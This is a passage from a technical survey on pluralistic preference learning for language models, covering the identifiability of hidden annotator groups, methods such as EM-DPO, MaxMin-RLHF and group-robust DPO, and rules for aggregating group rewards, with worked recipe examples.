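An algorithm that looks for two groups will find the division that best predicts choices, which may not be the one the developer cares about. Suppose people differ both in politics and in whether they like long answers, with all four combinations equally common. Each person compares 20 pairs of answers, 15 that differ only in length and five that differ only in political slant. People choose the answer that matches their preference 80% of the time.

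Two groups that differ in their taste for length have rewards that can predict 72.5% of choices, compared with only 57.5% for two groups that differ in politics. The algorithm will therefore choose the division by length, and each group will contain equal numbers from both political sides. The developer could use four groups, balance the comparisons, or include length as a known feature so that the groups capture other differences.

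Differences in topic can also distort the groups. The E-step leaves out which requests a person saw, because Chidambaram and colleagues assume that requests are unrelated to type. That assumption is reasonable when a developer assigns requests at random, but people in PRISM chose their own topics. If some people ask mostly about cooking and others mostly about politics, one policy may become better at predicting choices about cooking and the other choices about politics. The algorithm could then group people by topic even if they would all make the same choices when shown the same answers.

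The k-means method in Chidambaram and colleagues' experiments is even more vulnerable to this problem, because it averages numerical representations of all the texts a person preferred. The average reflects what the texts were about as well as why the person liked them. EM-DPO starts from groups formed this way, so it may also divide people by topic.

*MiCRo* (2025) learns several reward functions and uses a network to set their weights for each request. One function might matter more for medical questions and another for jokes. The model can therefore represent people who apply different standards to different requests, but its functions may not correspond to different kinds of people.

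To find out whether inferred groups differ in their values or in the topics they asked about, a developer could have members of every group compare the same answers. If the groups make the same choices, the algorithm has probably sorted people by topic. With existing data, the developer can assign people to groups using their comparisons on one topic, then test whether group membership predicts their choices on another. A grouping that predicts choices only on the original topic may still be useful there, but it isn't evidence of a general difference in values.

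## When can hidden groups be recovered from comparisons at all?

EM returns as many groups as a developer asks for, even when the data don't contain enough information to determine them. Before choosing an algorithm, we should therefore ask whether two different populations could have produced exactly the same data. If they could, no algorithm can tell them apart, however many people take part.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this definition to hidden groups. The groups' rewards and sizes determine the probability of every possible choice. These rewards and sizes are identifiable if no others give the same probabilities, apart from listing the groups in a different order. The definition ignores sampling error and computing time, so an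 identifiable quantity can still be very hard to estimate.

### Opposite preferences cancel out

Chidambaram and colleagues proved the central negative result for rewards of the form $r(y) = \beta^\top\psi(y)$, where $\psi(y)$ lists known features of an answer and $\beta$ holds a person's coefficients. Suppose half the people have coefficients $\beta$, the other half have $-\beta$, and each person makes one comparison. If the first half's reward difference for a pair is $t$, the second half's is $-t$. A randomly drawn person then picks the first answer with probability

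$$\tfrac12\sigma(t)+\tfrac12\sigma(-t)=\tfrac12\sigma(t)+\tfrac12\big(1-\sigma(t)\big)=\tfrac12.$$

This holds for every pair and every $\beta$, so a population divided over answer length, one divided over politics and one indifferent to everything all produce the same 50-50 data.

The split doesn't have to be even. If 60% of people have $\beta$ and 40% have $-\beta$, the chance of picking the first answer is $0.4+0.2\,\sigma(t)$. The chance is the same if 20% have $\beta$ and 80% are indifferent. Any group can cancel an equally large group with opposite preferences, and the data then look as if both were indifferent.

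*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds the possibility that people would have declined to choose if the form had let them.

To see what single comparisons do reveal, take one feature, on which two answers differ by a small amount $x$. The average choice rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\beta x)]=\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{4}\mathbb{E}[\beta]\,x-\tfrac{1}{48}\mathbb{E}[\beta^3]\,x^3+\dots$$

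Only odd powers appear, so comparisons at many values of $x$ reveal the averages of $\beta$, $\beta^3$ and so on, but not the average of $\beta^2$, which measures how strong preferences are regardless of their direction. The average preference is identifiable here because the choice curve is nearly straight when answers are nearly equal. This is consistent with the impossibility results in the first section, which place no restrictions on each answer's reward, so that one pair of answers gives no information about another.

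### Shared objectives prevent the cancellation

Under the shared-objectives assumption, nobody can have the opposite of another person's weights, because weights cannot be negative. Suppose a developer has already learned the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness by asking about each separately. If a person's weights are $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, then

$$\alpha^2=\alpha^3+\alpha^2(1-\alpha).$$

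Both terms on the right are of third order, so varied single comparisons determine their averages, which give the missing average of $\alpha^2$. The same method gives the averages of all the other even powers. Therefore, if rewards are weighted averages and everyone chooses equally consistently, one binary comparison per person is enough, in principle, to determine how the weights are distributed.

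In practice, hidden groups can be recovered only if the compared answers differ a lot. Suppose half the people put a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness and half put 0.8. If two answers are equally harmless and differ by 1 unit of helpfulness, 62.0% of choices favour the more helpful one. If everyone had a weight of 0.5, the figure would be 62.2%. It would take roughly 140,000 comparisons for this gap to reach twice its standard error. With a difference of 4 units, the figures are 82.5% and 88.1%, and about 190 comparisons are enough. But the developer also needs pairs that differ in harmlessness, because a common weight of 0.39 on helpfulness would also give 82.5%.

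Even then, the developer learns only the sizes and weights of the groups. A single choice can't show which group a particular person belongs to.

### Why a third option helps

In 2012, the economist Jeremy Fox and three colleagues proved that one choice per person can determine the whole distribution of $\beta$ if people choose from at least three options. The theorem assumes linear rewards, as above, and the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to $e^{r}$. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, there are four conditions:

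- **Options.** Each person picks the best of three or more.
- **Variation.** Each option's features take every value in some region around zero. For a chatbot, the answers must vary in length separately from helpfulness, for example, and some must be nearly equal.
- **Independence.** People's preferences are unrelated to the options they see. This fails if people choose their own topics and topic goes with taste.
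- **Few extreme preferences.** If $m_l$ is the average of $\|\beta\|^l$, the sum of $m_l^{-1/l}$ over all $l$ must be infinite. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this, and so does any finite number of types.

To see why the third option matters, suppose answer A is worth 2 to half the people and −2 to the other half, while everyone gives the alternatives 0. Against one alternative, people who like A choose it 88% of the time and people who dislike it choose it 12% of the time, so its overall share is 50%, the same as if everyone were indifferent. Against two alternatives, indifferent people would choose A a third of the time, but those who like it choose it 79% of the time and those who dislike it 6%. A's overall share is then 42.5% instead of 33.3%, because a share that starts at one third can rise further than it can fall.

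If everyone mildly liked A, that could also produce 42.5%, which is why the theorem requires variation. An answer with the opposite features would get 42.5% from the divided population but only 25% from the one that mildly likes A.

This evidence depends on the choice formula being right. If people tend to pick whichever answer is least like the others, A's share could exceed a third even if everyone had the same tastes.

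### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people who picked the phrase that best suited their personality. The 990 phrases come from a personality test. Each scores −1, 0 or +1 on one of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For example, "Act wild and crazy" scores +1 on extraversion.

The population was 30% type 1, 30% type 2 and 40% type 3. Type 1 had coefficients (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5) on the five traits, type 2 had the same coefficients with the signs reversed, and type 3 had (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). Each person made one choice, from two phrases in one version and three in the other. With two phrases, the combined choices of types 1 and 2 look the same as those of a group of the same size that is indifferent.

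The researchers ran EM-DPO on both versions and compared it with DPO trained on k-means groups and DPO trained on everyone together. They also trained policies on a large dataset with the true labels. For each type, the table gives the accuracy of the policy that suited it best.

| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
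| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| k-means groups, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| k-means groups, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Everyone together | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| True labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third option raised EM-DPO's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points for type 1 and 3.4 for type 2, and lowered it by 1.7 for type 3. The direction agrees with the theory, but 58.4% is far below the roughly 76% that policies trained on true labels reached. Among the methods that didn't use labels, the one without grouping was most accurate for type 3, presumably because the opposed types' preferences cancelled out, leaving only type 3's to learn.

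Some of the gain may come from the extra information in each answer, since picking the best of three phrases shows that one beat two others, rather than just one. The k-means groups also improved with three options, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. A fairer test would compare equal amounts of information, for example by giving the two-option version more people. The scores slightly above 50% with two options are weak evidence of success, because choosing the best of several policies for each type will usually find one that scores above 50% by chance.

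### Many varied comparisons from each person

If one person makes enough different comparisons, we can find that person's coefficients without using anyone else's comparisons. Suppose each response has two features. When one response is higher by 1 on the first feature only, the person picks it 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1. When one response is higher by 1 on both features, the person picks it 62% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.5. The first coefficient must therefore be 1, and the second must be −0.5 because the two add up to 0.5.

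In general, the log-odds determine $\beta$ uniquely if the matrix $U$, whose rows are the feature differences, has full rank, meaning that the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. This requires at least as many comparisons as features. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a language model with 7 billion parameters typically represents an answer by 4,096 numbers, while the median annotator in PRISM made 19 comparisons. Even 4,096 comparisons would be too few, because the argument uses exact choice probabilities and a single choice gives only a rough estimate of its probability. If the developer already knows the rewards for three shared objectives, three kinds of comparison are enough, although each still needs repeating.

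### Two or three answers from the same person

Identifying every individual is more than we need to find the groups. As in the earlier example of the novices and the divided group, asking each person twice can show whether people really disagree. Return to the opposed halves, and suppose their reward difference for a pair is 2. Each person picks their preferred answer with probability $\sigma(2)\approx0.881$. Someone who judges the pair twice gives the same answer both times with probability

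$$0.881^2+0.119^2\approx0.79.$$

An indifferent person agrees with themselves only 50% of the time. With 20 people, the gap between that rate and the 79% expected from a stronger preference is about 2.6 standard errors. Weak preferences are harder to detect. If the reward difference is 0.5, people agree with themselves 53% of the time, and it takes about 1,100 people for the gap to reach two standard errors.

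Saravanan and colleagues give a general version that doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula. They code the two possible answers as +1 and −1 and assume that a person's repeated answers are independent apart from their lasting preference. The covariance between two such answers then equals the variance of people's average answers, which measures persistent disagreement. This covariance is also twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person's repeated answers differ. In the example, these rates are 50% and 21%, so the covariance is 0.58.

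To learn how many people would rather not have chosen, the developer has to offer "no preference" as a reply, because repeated answers don't show this. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, only the combination of repeated answers and a "no preference" reply reliably distinguished between noise, lasting disagreement and questions that people would rather not answer.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that binary comparisons cannot recover the distribution of preferences, even from infinitely many people, if each person makes only one comparison. They claim the same for any finite number of comparisons per person, but this fails for two. Suppose the same person compares answers that differ by $x_1$ and then answers that differ by $x_2$. The probability of picking the first option both times contains the term $\tfrac{1}{16}\mathbb{E}[\beta^2]\,x_1x_2$, which gives the missing average of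 $\beta^2$, and later terms give the averages of the other even powers. Two binary comparisons from the same person therefore determine the same distribution as one choice among three, provided that both differences vary independently and the theorem's other conditions hold.

That argument uses known features to connect different questions. If each person only answers the same question repeatedly, a classical result on mixtures of binomial distributions applies. With $K$ types, $2K-1$ answers from each person are necessary and sufficient to determine how often each type picks the first option and how common each type is. This equals the number of unknowns, since there are $K$ choice rates and $K-1$ shares.

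If there are two types of people, two answers from each person to the same question may not be enough to determine the types' sizes and preferences, but three are. Suppose half the people in one population pick A 88% of the time and the other half pick it 12% of the time. In a second population, 40% pick A 97% of the time and 60% pick it 19% of the time. In both populations, A is picked about 50% of the time overall, and 79% of people give the same answer twice. With a third answer, the share who pick A every time is 34% in the first population and 37% in the second. Three different questions can also work if the types differ on every question, because there are then seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies of answer patterns.

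### Recovering the average from repeated answers

A developer who wants only the average reward doesn't need to recover the groups, but a few repeated comparisons from each person may still not be enough. In its January 2024 data, *Arena*, a public website that ranks language models by users' votes, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* shows that ranking options by average utility requires a number of repeats that grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two averages. A simpler method, which estimates each person's reward difference within fixed limits and averages the results, requires a number of repeats that grows at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$.

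One of the better methods estimates a person's reward difference as $H_W-H_{d-W}$, where $W$ is the number of times they picked the first option in $d$ comparisons and $H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$. Strong preferences still take many comparisons to measure. In the first section's example, 70% of people prefer A by 2 and 30% prefer B by 8, so the true average favours B. The method's expected estimate favours B only after about 60 comparisons per person.

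Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same person to estimate the variance of reward differences, then adjust DPO's choice probabilities for it. Their formula is approximate: when half the people have a reward difference of 2 and the other half have −2, it gives a variance of 2.3 instead of the true 4. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses response times to recover the average from anonymous choices, but the groups can't be identified from the average alone.

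### Many people comparing the same few items

Zhang and colleagues show that with two types of people and at least five fixed items, unlinked binary comparisons almost always determine both types' rewards and shares. Unlike the results so far, this one doesn't need repeated answers, a third option or known features. Counting helps to explain why five items are needed. With five items, each type has four free reward differences and the types' shares add one more unknown, so there are nine unknowns and ten pairs. With four items, there are seven unknowns but only six pairs.

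"Almost always" here means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being one. Exactly opposed types are among these exceptions, so the theorem doesn't contradict the negative result. The theorem is of limited practical use to a developer, because recovering the groups takes enormous amounts of data when a population is close to an exception, and people on two sides of a political dispute may well be nearly opposed. The theorem also requires many people to compare the same items. Chatbot datasets usually contain only a few answers to each request, and without features, comparisons on one request don't help with another.

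Some populations can't be told apart even from full rankings. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by modeling each person as picking the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that with $m$ items, some populations with $(m+1)/2$ or more types are indistinguishable even if everyone ranks all the items. With three items, this can happen with only two types. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that the problem remains with a longer list if each person ranks only three items from it. The proof uses types that value one item differently and are indifferent among the rest. Fox's theorem avoids these exceptions because the options' features vary continuously instead of coming from a fixed list.

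### How much data does clustering need?

Identifiability concerns unlimited data, so developers also need to know how well clustering works with a limited number of comparisons. Park and colleagues bound the average amount of reward that people lose when they get their cluster's policy instead of their own best one. With $K$ clusters, $k$ learned features and $n$ comparisons per person, one part of the bound is proportional to

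$$\Big(\frac{kK\log(n/k)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

Recruiting more people doesn't reduce this part. With three features and four clusters, increasing the number of comparisons per person from 67 (the median in Community Alignment) to 1,000 reduces it by only about 40%. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the clusters match the real groups. If two groups would be content with the same policy, merging them reduces reward only slightly.

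In *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) come closer to guaranteeing the right groups, and they don't need to know how many groups there are. Their algorithm first estimates each person's coefficients and a margin of error. It links two people only if the distance between their estimates, plus both margins, is below a threshold. If the threshold is no larger than the smallest true distance between groups, the algorithm with high probability never links people from different groups. Each person's policy then uses the comparisons of everyone linked to them.

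The algorithm may fail to link someone with a wide margin to anyone else. The margin depends mainly on the direction of the feature space that their comparisons cover worst, not on how many comparisons they made. The published formula is also very conservative. With 100 people, three features, 95% confidence and groups half the maximum distance apart, two people with identical estimates would each need about 49,000 well-balanced comparisons before the algorithm linked them.

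In experiments on synthetic data and summaries of Reddit posts, the method's loss of reward was 61% smaller than that of k-means. A second version chooses extra comparisons for a user in the directions that existing data cover worst. After 500 extra comparisons, its loss was 58% smaller than with comparisons chosen at random.

### What to collect

The easiest improvement is to store a code that links each annotator's answers, which need not reveal who the person is. To protect privacy, a developer could give each annotator a new code every ten comparisons or so. This would still link enough answers to detect lasting disagreement but would make it harder to build a profile of anyone.

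Repeated questions are most useful where the pooled choices are close to 50-50. If 99% of people pick the same answer, there is little room for hidden disagreement. Only some of the questions should be repeats, because varied questions are needed to show whether people who disagree about one thing also disagree about another.

Showing three answers at once helps most when annotators' choices cannot be linked at all, although it gives annotators more to read. Developers who already show three or more answers should store each choice together with the full set of answers shown. If they split the choice into winner-loser pairs and treat these as ordinary comparisons, they can mistake division for agreement. In the earlier example of a population divided over answer A, A would win about 60% of its pairs, which looks as if everyone mildly prefers A.

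## How are the groups' rewards turned into a policy?

Suppose the cooking website has learned one reward function for parents and another for hobby cooks, but its front page must show everyone the same recipe. Someone has to choose a rule for combining the two rewards. Shirali and colleagues describe this choice as a social and policy question rather than a purely technical one. The technical part is finding the policy that scores best under that rule when the rewards, and sometimes the groups, are uncertain.

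### Four rules and four recipes

The table gives each group's reward for four recipes. Bold marks the best value under each rule.

| Recipe | Parents | Hobby cooks | Sum | Product | Lower reward | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omelette | 20 | 2 | **22** | 40 | 2 | 7 |
| Stir-fry | 16 | 5 | 21 | 80 | 5 | **4** |
| Curry | 11 | 8 | 19 | **88** | 8 | 9 |
| Risotto | 9 | 9 | 18 | 81 | **9** | 11 |

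The utilitarian rule maximises the sum and picks the omelette. The Nash rule maximises the product, which is small if either group gets very little, and picks the curry. The egalitarian rule maximises the lower reward and picks the risotto. A group's regret is the reward its favourite recipe would give it minus the reward it gets. The stir-fry minimises the larger regret, with a regret of 4 units for each group.

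Zhong and colleagues treat the sum, product and minimum as cases of the exponent formula from the shared-objectives section, applied to groups instead of objectives. An exponent of 1 gives the average, 0 gives the geometric mean (which ranks policies as the product does), and minus infinity gives the minimum.

If the site may choose at random which recipe to show, only the Nash choice changes. Showing the curry 77% of the time and the stir-fry 23% gives the groups expected rewards whose product is 88.8, slightly above the 88 from always showing the curry.

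Each recipe also maximises some weighted sum of the two rewards. The omelette wins if parents get more than 43% of the weight, and the risotto wins if they get less than 33%. Between those weights, the stir-fry wins on one side of 37.5% and the curry on the other. In this example, a fairly small change in the weights has the same effect as switching to a different rule.

### Comparing one group's rewards with another's

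Comparisons of answers don't establish a zero point for anyone's rewards or a common unit across groups. The rules for turning the groups' rewards into a policy differ in which of these they need.

The groups' rewards must be in the same unit before they are summed. If we tripled the hobby cooks' rewards, the risotto would have the highest sum, at 36. Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change the ranking, because it changes every recipe's sum by the same amount.

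The product requires a zero point for each group but no common unit. Tripling one group's rewards triples every product, so the ranking stays the same. But adding 5 to the hobby cooks' rewards changes the choice from the curry to the stir-fry. Zhong and colleagues make all rewards positive by adding a fixed constant, and they acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies. If we add 10 to every reward in the table, the stir-fry has the highest product, and if we add 100, the omelette does. With a large enough constant, the product ranks recipes the same way as the sum.

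Taking the minimum of the groups' rewards requires those rewards to share both a unit and a zero. For example, parents with a reward of 9 must be exactly as well off as hobby cooks with a reward of 9.

The regret rule requires only that the groups' rewards share a unit, because subtraction removes the zero point. However, its choice also depends on which recipes are available. Suppose the site adds a duck confit that hobby cooks value at 15 and parents at 0. The regret rule then switches from the stir-fry to the curry, although no rule would pick the duck. The other three rules' choices stay the same.

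In the Bradley-Terry model, the unit of a group's rewards reflects how consistently its members choose, which is a weak reason to treat the groups' units as equal. One convention rescales each group's rewards so that its worst recipe scores 0 and its best scores 1, and all four rules then pick the stir-fry. The disagreement in the table therefore comes as much from the scale as from different ideas of fairness.

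The sum and the product also depend on how many groups there are. If a clustering algorithm splits the hobby cooks into three groups with identical tastes and every group counts equally, the sum picks the risotto, just as it did when we tripled their rewards. The product picks it even if they are split into only two groups. Weighting each group by its number of members prevents this. Duplicate groups don't affect the minimum or the largest regret.

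### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the egalitarian rule to language models. They begin with a result about pooling. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters of the pooled reward, $\phi_u^*$ those of group $u$'s own reward, $\eta(u)$ the group's share of the data, and $D$ an upper limit on the size of an answer's feature vector. Then

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}.$$

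Here $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups and one pair of answers, it is the difference between the two groups' rates of choosing the first answer. The guaranteed error is nine times as large for a 10% minority as for a 90% majority.

Chakraborty and colleagues then derive what they call an impossibility result. They score policies by the group's reward minus the KL penalty, and measure the gap between the group's own best policy and the policy trained on the pooled reward. They state that this gap is at least proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. This can't hold for groups that are nearly alike. The gap equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two policies, so halving a small difference in rewards halves $\epsilon$ but divides the gap by about four. A bound proportional to the square of $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ would avoid the conflict.

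When the groups' best policies differ, no single policy can be best for every group, whether it comes from pooling or from MaxMin-RLHF. The result is therefore a reason to keep the groups' rewards separate, but it doesn't favour the egalitarian rule over the others.

The method first learns several reward functions with expectation-maximisation. It then looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi\Big[\min_u \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

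Chakraborty and colleagues used film reviews to show why this is needed. The majority wanted positive text and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted short text and didn't care about sentiment. Training on pooled feedback produced very positive text but didn't satisfy the minority's preference for brevity. A short, positive review would have pleased both groups, so the example shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when a good compromise exists.

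The egalitarian rule does not depend on group size. Suppose the website also has a porridge recipe that everyone values at 3, and that ten of its 10,000 readers value every other recipe at 1. The rule picks the porridge. The ten readers gain 2 units each, while the others drop from 9 to 3. Someone might defend this if the ten are a real group with urgent needs, but if they are an accident of clustering, nobody benefits. Small groups also tend to have the least reliable reward models, as Mukherjee and colleagues pointed out.

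### Training on the worst group's loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-case idea to DPO, without a separate reward model. Every comparison needs a group label. The method looks for the policy with the smallest worst-group loss,

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g),$$

where $D_g$ contains group $g$'s comparisons. Training works like a game between the policy and a set of group weights $\alpha_g$ that sum to one. The weights move towards groups with high losses, and the policy tries to reduce the weighted loss.

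At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison at random and calculates its loss $\ell$ under the current policy. If the comparison comes from group $g$, which supplied $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons, the algorithm multiplies the group's weight $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell N/N_g)$ and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the policy, counting the comparison in proportion to $\alpha_g N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for drawing comparisons from small groups less often.

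Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their average losses stay at 0.7 and 0.4, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.01. The group with the higher loss has about 57% of the weight after 100 steps and about 95% after 1,000. In practice, its loss should fall as its weight rises, which slows the shift. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the gap between the worst-group loss and its minimum shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, under conditions that hold when only the model's last layer is trained.

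A high loss doesn't always mean that a policy serves a group badly. The lowest achievable loss is about 0.20 for a group whose members pick their preferred answer 95% of the time, and 0.69 for a group whose members choose at random. The algorithm would keep shifting weight to the random group, although training could not lower its loss below 0.69. An inferred group that mixes people with opposite tastes would attract weight in the same way.

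Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name or description to the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. A flexible enough policy wouldn't have to compromise between groups, so the worst-case goal mainly affects how the groups share the model's limited capacity and training. This method requires the developer to know which group each user belongs to.

In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, Ramesh and colleagues' method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO. They also tried weighting each comparison inversely to its group's size. This simpler correction came closer to their method when the groups differed only in size, but had no effect when the groups were equally large and one was harder to learn.

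They also trained Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on GlobalOpinionQA polls from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, this time using IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Over five runs, the robust version improved loss and accuracy for the country where the model did worst, and narrowed the gap between countries. The starting model was already less accurate for the two countries that ended up with the most weight, so the method was correcting a weakness from before preference training. The experiment left out disagreement within countries, because it treated each country's most popular answer to a question as the preferred one.

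Ramesh and colleagues say that their method offers little advantage when groups supply similar amounts of data and their preferences are equally hard to learn. It may also lower average performance. They suggest a compromise between average and worst-case performance, but leave open how to set the balance.

### Allowing for uncertain rewards

A rule can pick the wrong policy because a group's reward is badly estimated. Zhong and colleagues guard against this by being pessimistic. For each labelled group $m$, they construct a set $\Theta_m$ of reward parameters that remain plausible given the data. They then value every policy at the least favourable parameters in those sets. For the Nash rule, the value is

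$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta_1\in\Theta_1,\dots,\theta_M\in\Theta_M}\;\prod_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\mathbb{E}_s\big[R_{\theta_m}(s,\pi(s))\big]\Big)^{1/M},$$

where $s$ is a request and $\pi(s)$ is the policy's answer. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest value. The sum and the minimum can take the place of the product.

Suppose the parents' rewards are known exactly, but hobby cooks have rarely compared curries. The hobby cooks' reward for the curry is 8, give or take 3, while their rewards for the other three recipes are accurate to within 0.5. The worst-case products are $20\times1.5=30$ for the omelette, $16\times4.5=72$ for the stir-fry, $11\times5=55$ for the curry and $9\times8.5=76.5$ for the risotto. The pessimistic rule therefore picks the risotto, although the curry has the highest product under the best estimates.

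This protects everyone from a recipe that only seems good because its estimate happened to be too high. But it can also disadvantage a group that gave little feedback, because the rule undervalues favourites that the group rarely had a chance to compare.

Some groups may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no reward function fits their preferences. For these cases, Zhong and colleagues look for a policy that does at least as well as any alternative in the groups' combined pairwise choices. This avoids comparing units of reward between groups but ignores how strongly anyone feels.

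### Moving towards a target

Xiong and Singh start from what each group would find acceptable. Under their shared-objectives assumption, a policy has a vector of expected rewards, one for each objective, after subtracting the KL penalty. Group $n$'s target set contains every non-negative vector for which the reward formula, with that group's weights and exponent, gives at least the value the group requires.

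They propose two goals. Consensus means getting as close as possible to the vectors that satisfy every group at once. "Malfare" combines the distances $d_n$ to the groups' separate target sets:

$$\Big(\sum_n \zeta_n\, d_n^{\,2q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad q\ge1,$$

where $\zeta_n$ is the weight on group $n$. With $q=1$ this is a weighted sum of squared distances, and a larger $q$ gives more influence to the group furthest from its target.

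For example, suppose the current policy scores 1 on harmlessness and 3 on humour. One group wants at least 2 on both, and the other wants an average of at least 3. The nearest point that satisfies the first group is (2, 3). The nearest point that satisfies the second is (2, 4), which also satisfies the first. Under consensus, the policy should therefore increase harmlessness and humour equally. If the groups count equally and $q=1$, minimising malfare puts two thirds of the weight on harmlessness, because both groups need more of it and only one needs more humour.

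Once we know the direction, the next step is an ordinary linear problem. Moving as far as possible in a given direction means maximising a weighted sum of the objective rewards. If the developer already has a policy $\pi_i$ trained for each objective, the best policy for weights $w_i$ has a simple form:

$$\pi(y)\propto\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

The algorithm uses this policy, measures its rewards, finds the nearest acceptable point again and updates the direction. Repeating these steps solves a non-linear problem as a series of linear ones, with no retraining when a group changes its requirements.

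With unlimited data, the error after $T$ rounds falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ for consensus and $T^{-1/(2q)}$ for malfare. With $q=2$, halving the malfare bound takes 16 times as many rounds. In their experiments, Xiong and Singh used seven rounds and estimated the rewards from 100 samples.

The test of the consensus version used Llama 2 7B and two groups. One group had an exponent of 0.5 and the weights shown below, and the other cared only about its lowest objective. The comparison method was a variant of MaxMin-RLHF, trained on the lowest of the two objective rewards and a score based on the first group's formula. The table gives the distance from the common target, so lower is better.

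| Weights of the first group | Harmlessness and humour, projection | Harmlessness and humour, max-min variant | Harmlessness and helpfulness, projection | Harmlessness and helpfulness, max-min variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | **0.408** | 0.992 | **0.230** | 1.073 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | **0.577** | 1.171 | **0.052** | 0.123 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.708 | **0.429** | **0.015** | 0.261 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | **0.619** | 1.342 | **0.067** | 0.204 |
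| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.406 | **0.208** | 0.184 | **0.121** |

The projection method came closer to the target in three of five cases for harmlessness and humour, and in four of five for harmlessness and helpfulness. Its results also varied less. But Xiong and Singh scored both methods by distance from the target, which only the projection method is designed to minimise.

The test with helpfulness also has only one group in effect, because the second group requires that neither reward be negative, and the first group's target set already excludes negative rewards. The projection method's distances are almost the same as when Xiong and Singh ran it for the first group alone. In both tests the groups are formulas, so the results provide little evidence about conflicts between people.

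In a simpler test with one group, the goal was to raise the lower of two objective rewards. MaxMin-RLHF did better for harmlessness and humour, with a minimum of 1.146 compared with 1.097 for the projection method. The projection method did better for harmlessness and helpfulness, with a minimum of 0.034 compared with −0.135 for MaxMin-RLHF.

### Limiting the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues use regret to combine the policies that EM-DPO trains for its inferred groups. If $\pi_k$ is the policy for group $k$ and $r_k$ is the group's reward, the regret of a common policy $\pi$ is

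$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}[r_k(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_k(y)].$$

The reward that DPO implies is enough to calculate regret, because its unknown constant cancels out. The method then looks for a policy whose largest regret is small, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The version that Chidambaram and colleagues tested starts with equal weights on the groups. It trains one policy with DPO on everyone's comparisons, weighting each person's comparisons by the weights of the groups they probably belong to. After a few batches, it calculates each group's regret, shifts weight towards groups with more regret and continues training. Chidambaram and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation because it keeps the existing policies and only chooses how often to use each one.

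On GlobalOpinionQA, the largest regret was 1.73, for Mexico, and no other group had any. This was 46% lower than the largest regret under plain DPO, 3.18. Using the group policies equally often gave 3.54. On the simulated personality data, the largest regret was 3.44, only 17% lower than the 4.14 under plain DPO, and one group's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74. Using the group policies equally often gave 6.26.

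A regret of zero means the common policy scored at least as well as the group's own policy under the group's implied reward. This is possible because each group's policy maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so another policy can earn more reward by moving further.

These figures rely on rewards and groups that EM-DPO inferred. Chidambaram and colleagues assume at this stage that EM-DPO found the right groups, but it used four groups for the three simulated types in the personality data. Even with three options per question, its best policies predicted only 58% of the choices made by two of those types. Low regret under the inferred rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that the simulated people would be satisfied.

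### When people are in the wrong group

Suppose a clustering algorithm puts some parents among the hobby cooks, where they make up 20% of the group. If the fitted reward is roughly the average of the members' rewards, the hobby cooks appear to value the four recipes at 5.6, 7.2, 8.6 and 9 instead of 2, 5, 8 and 9.

| Rule | Choice with correct groups | Choice with misplaced parents |
|---|---|---|
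| Highest sum | Omelette | Omelette |
| Highest product | Curry | Stir-fry |
| Highest minimum | Risotto | Risotto |
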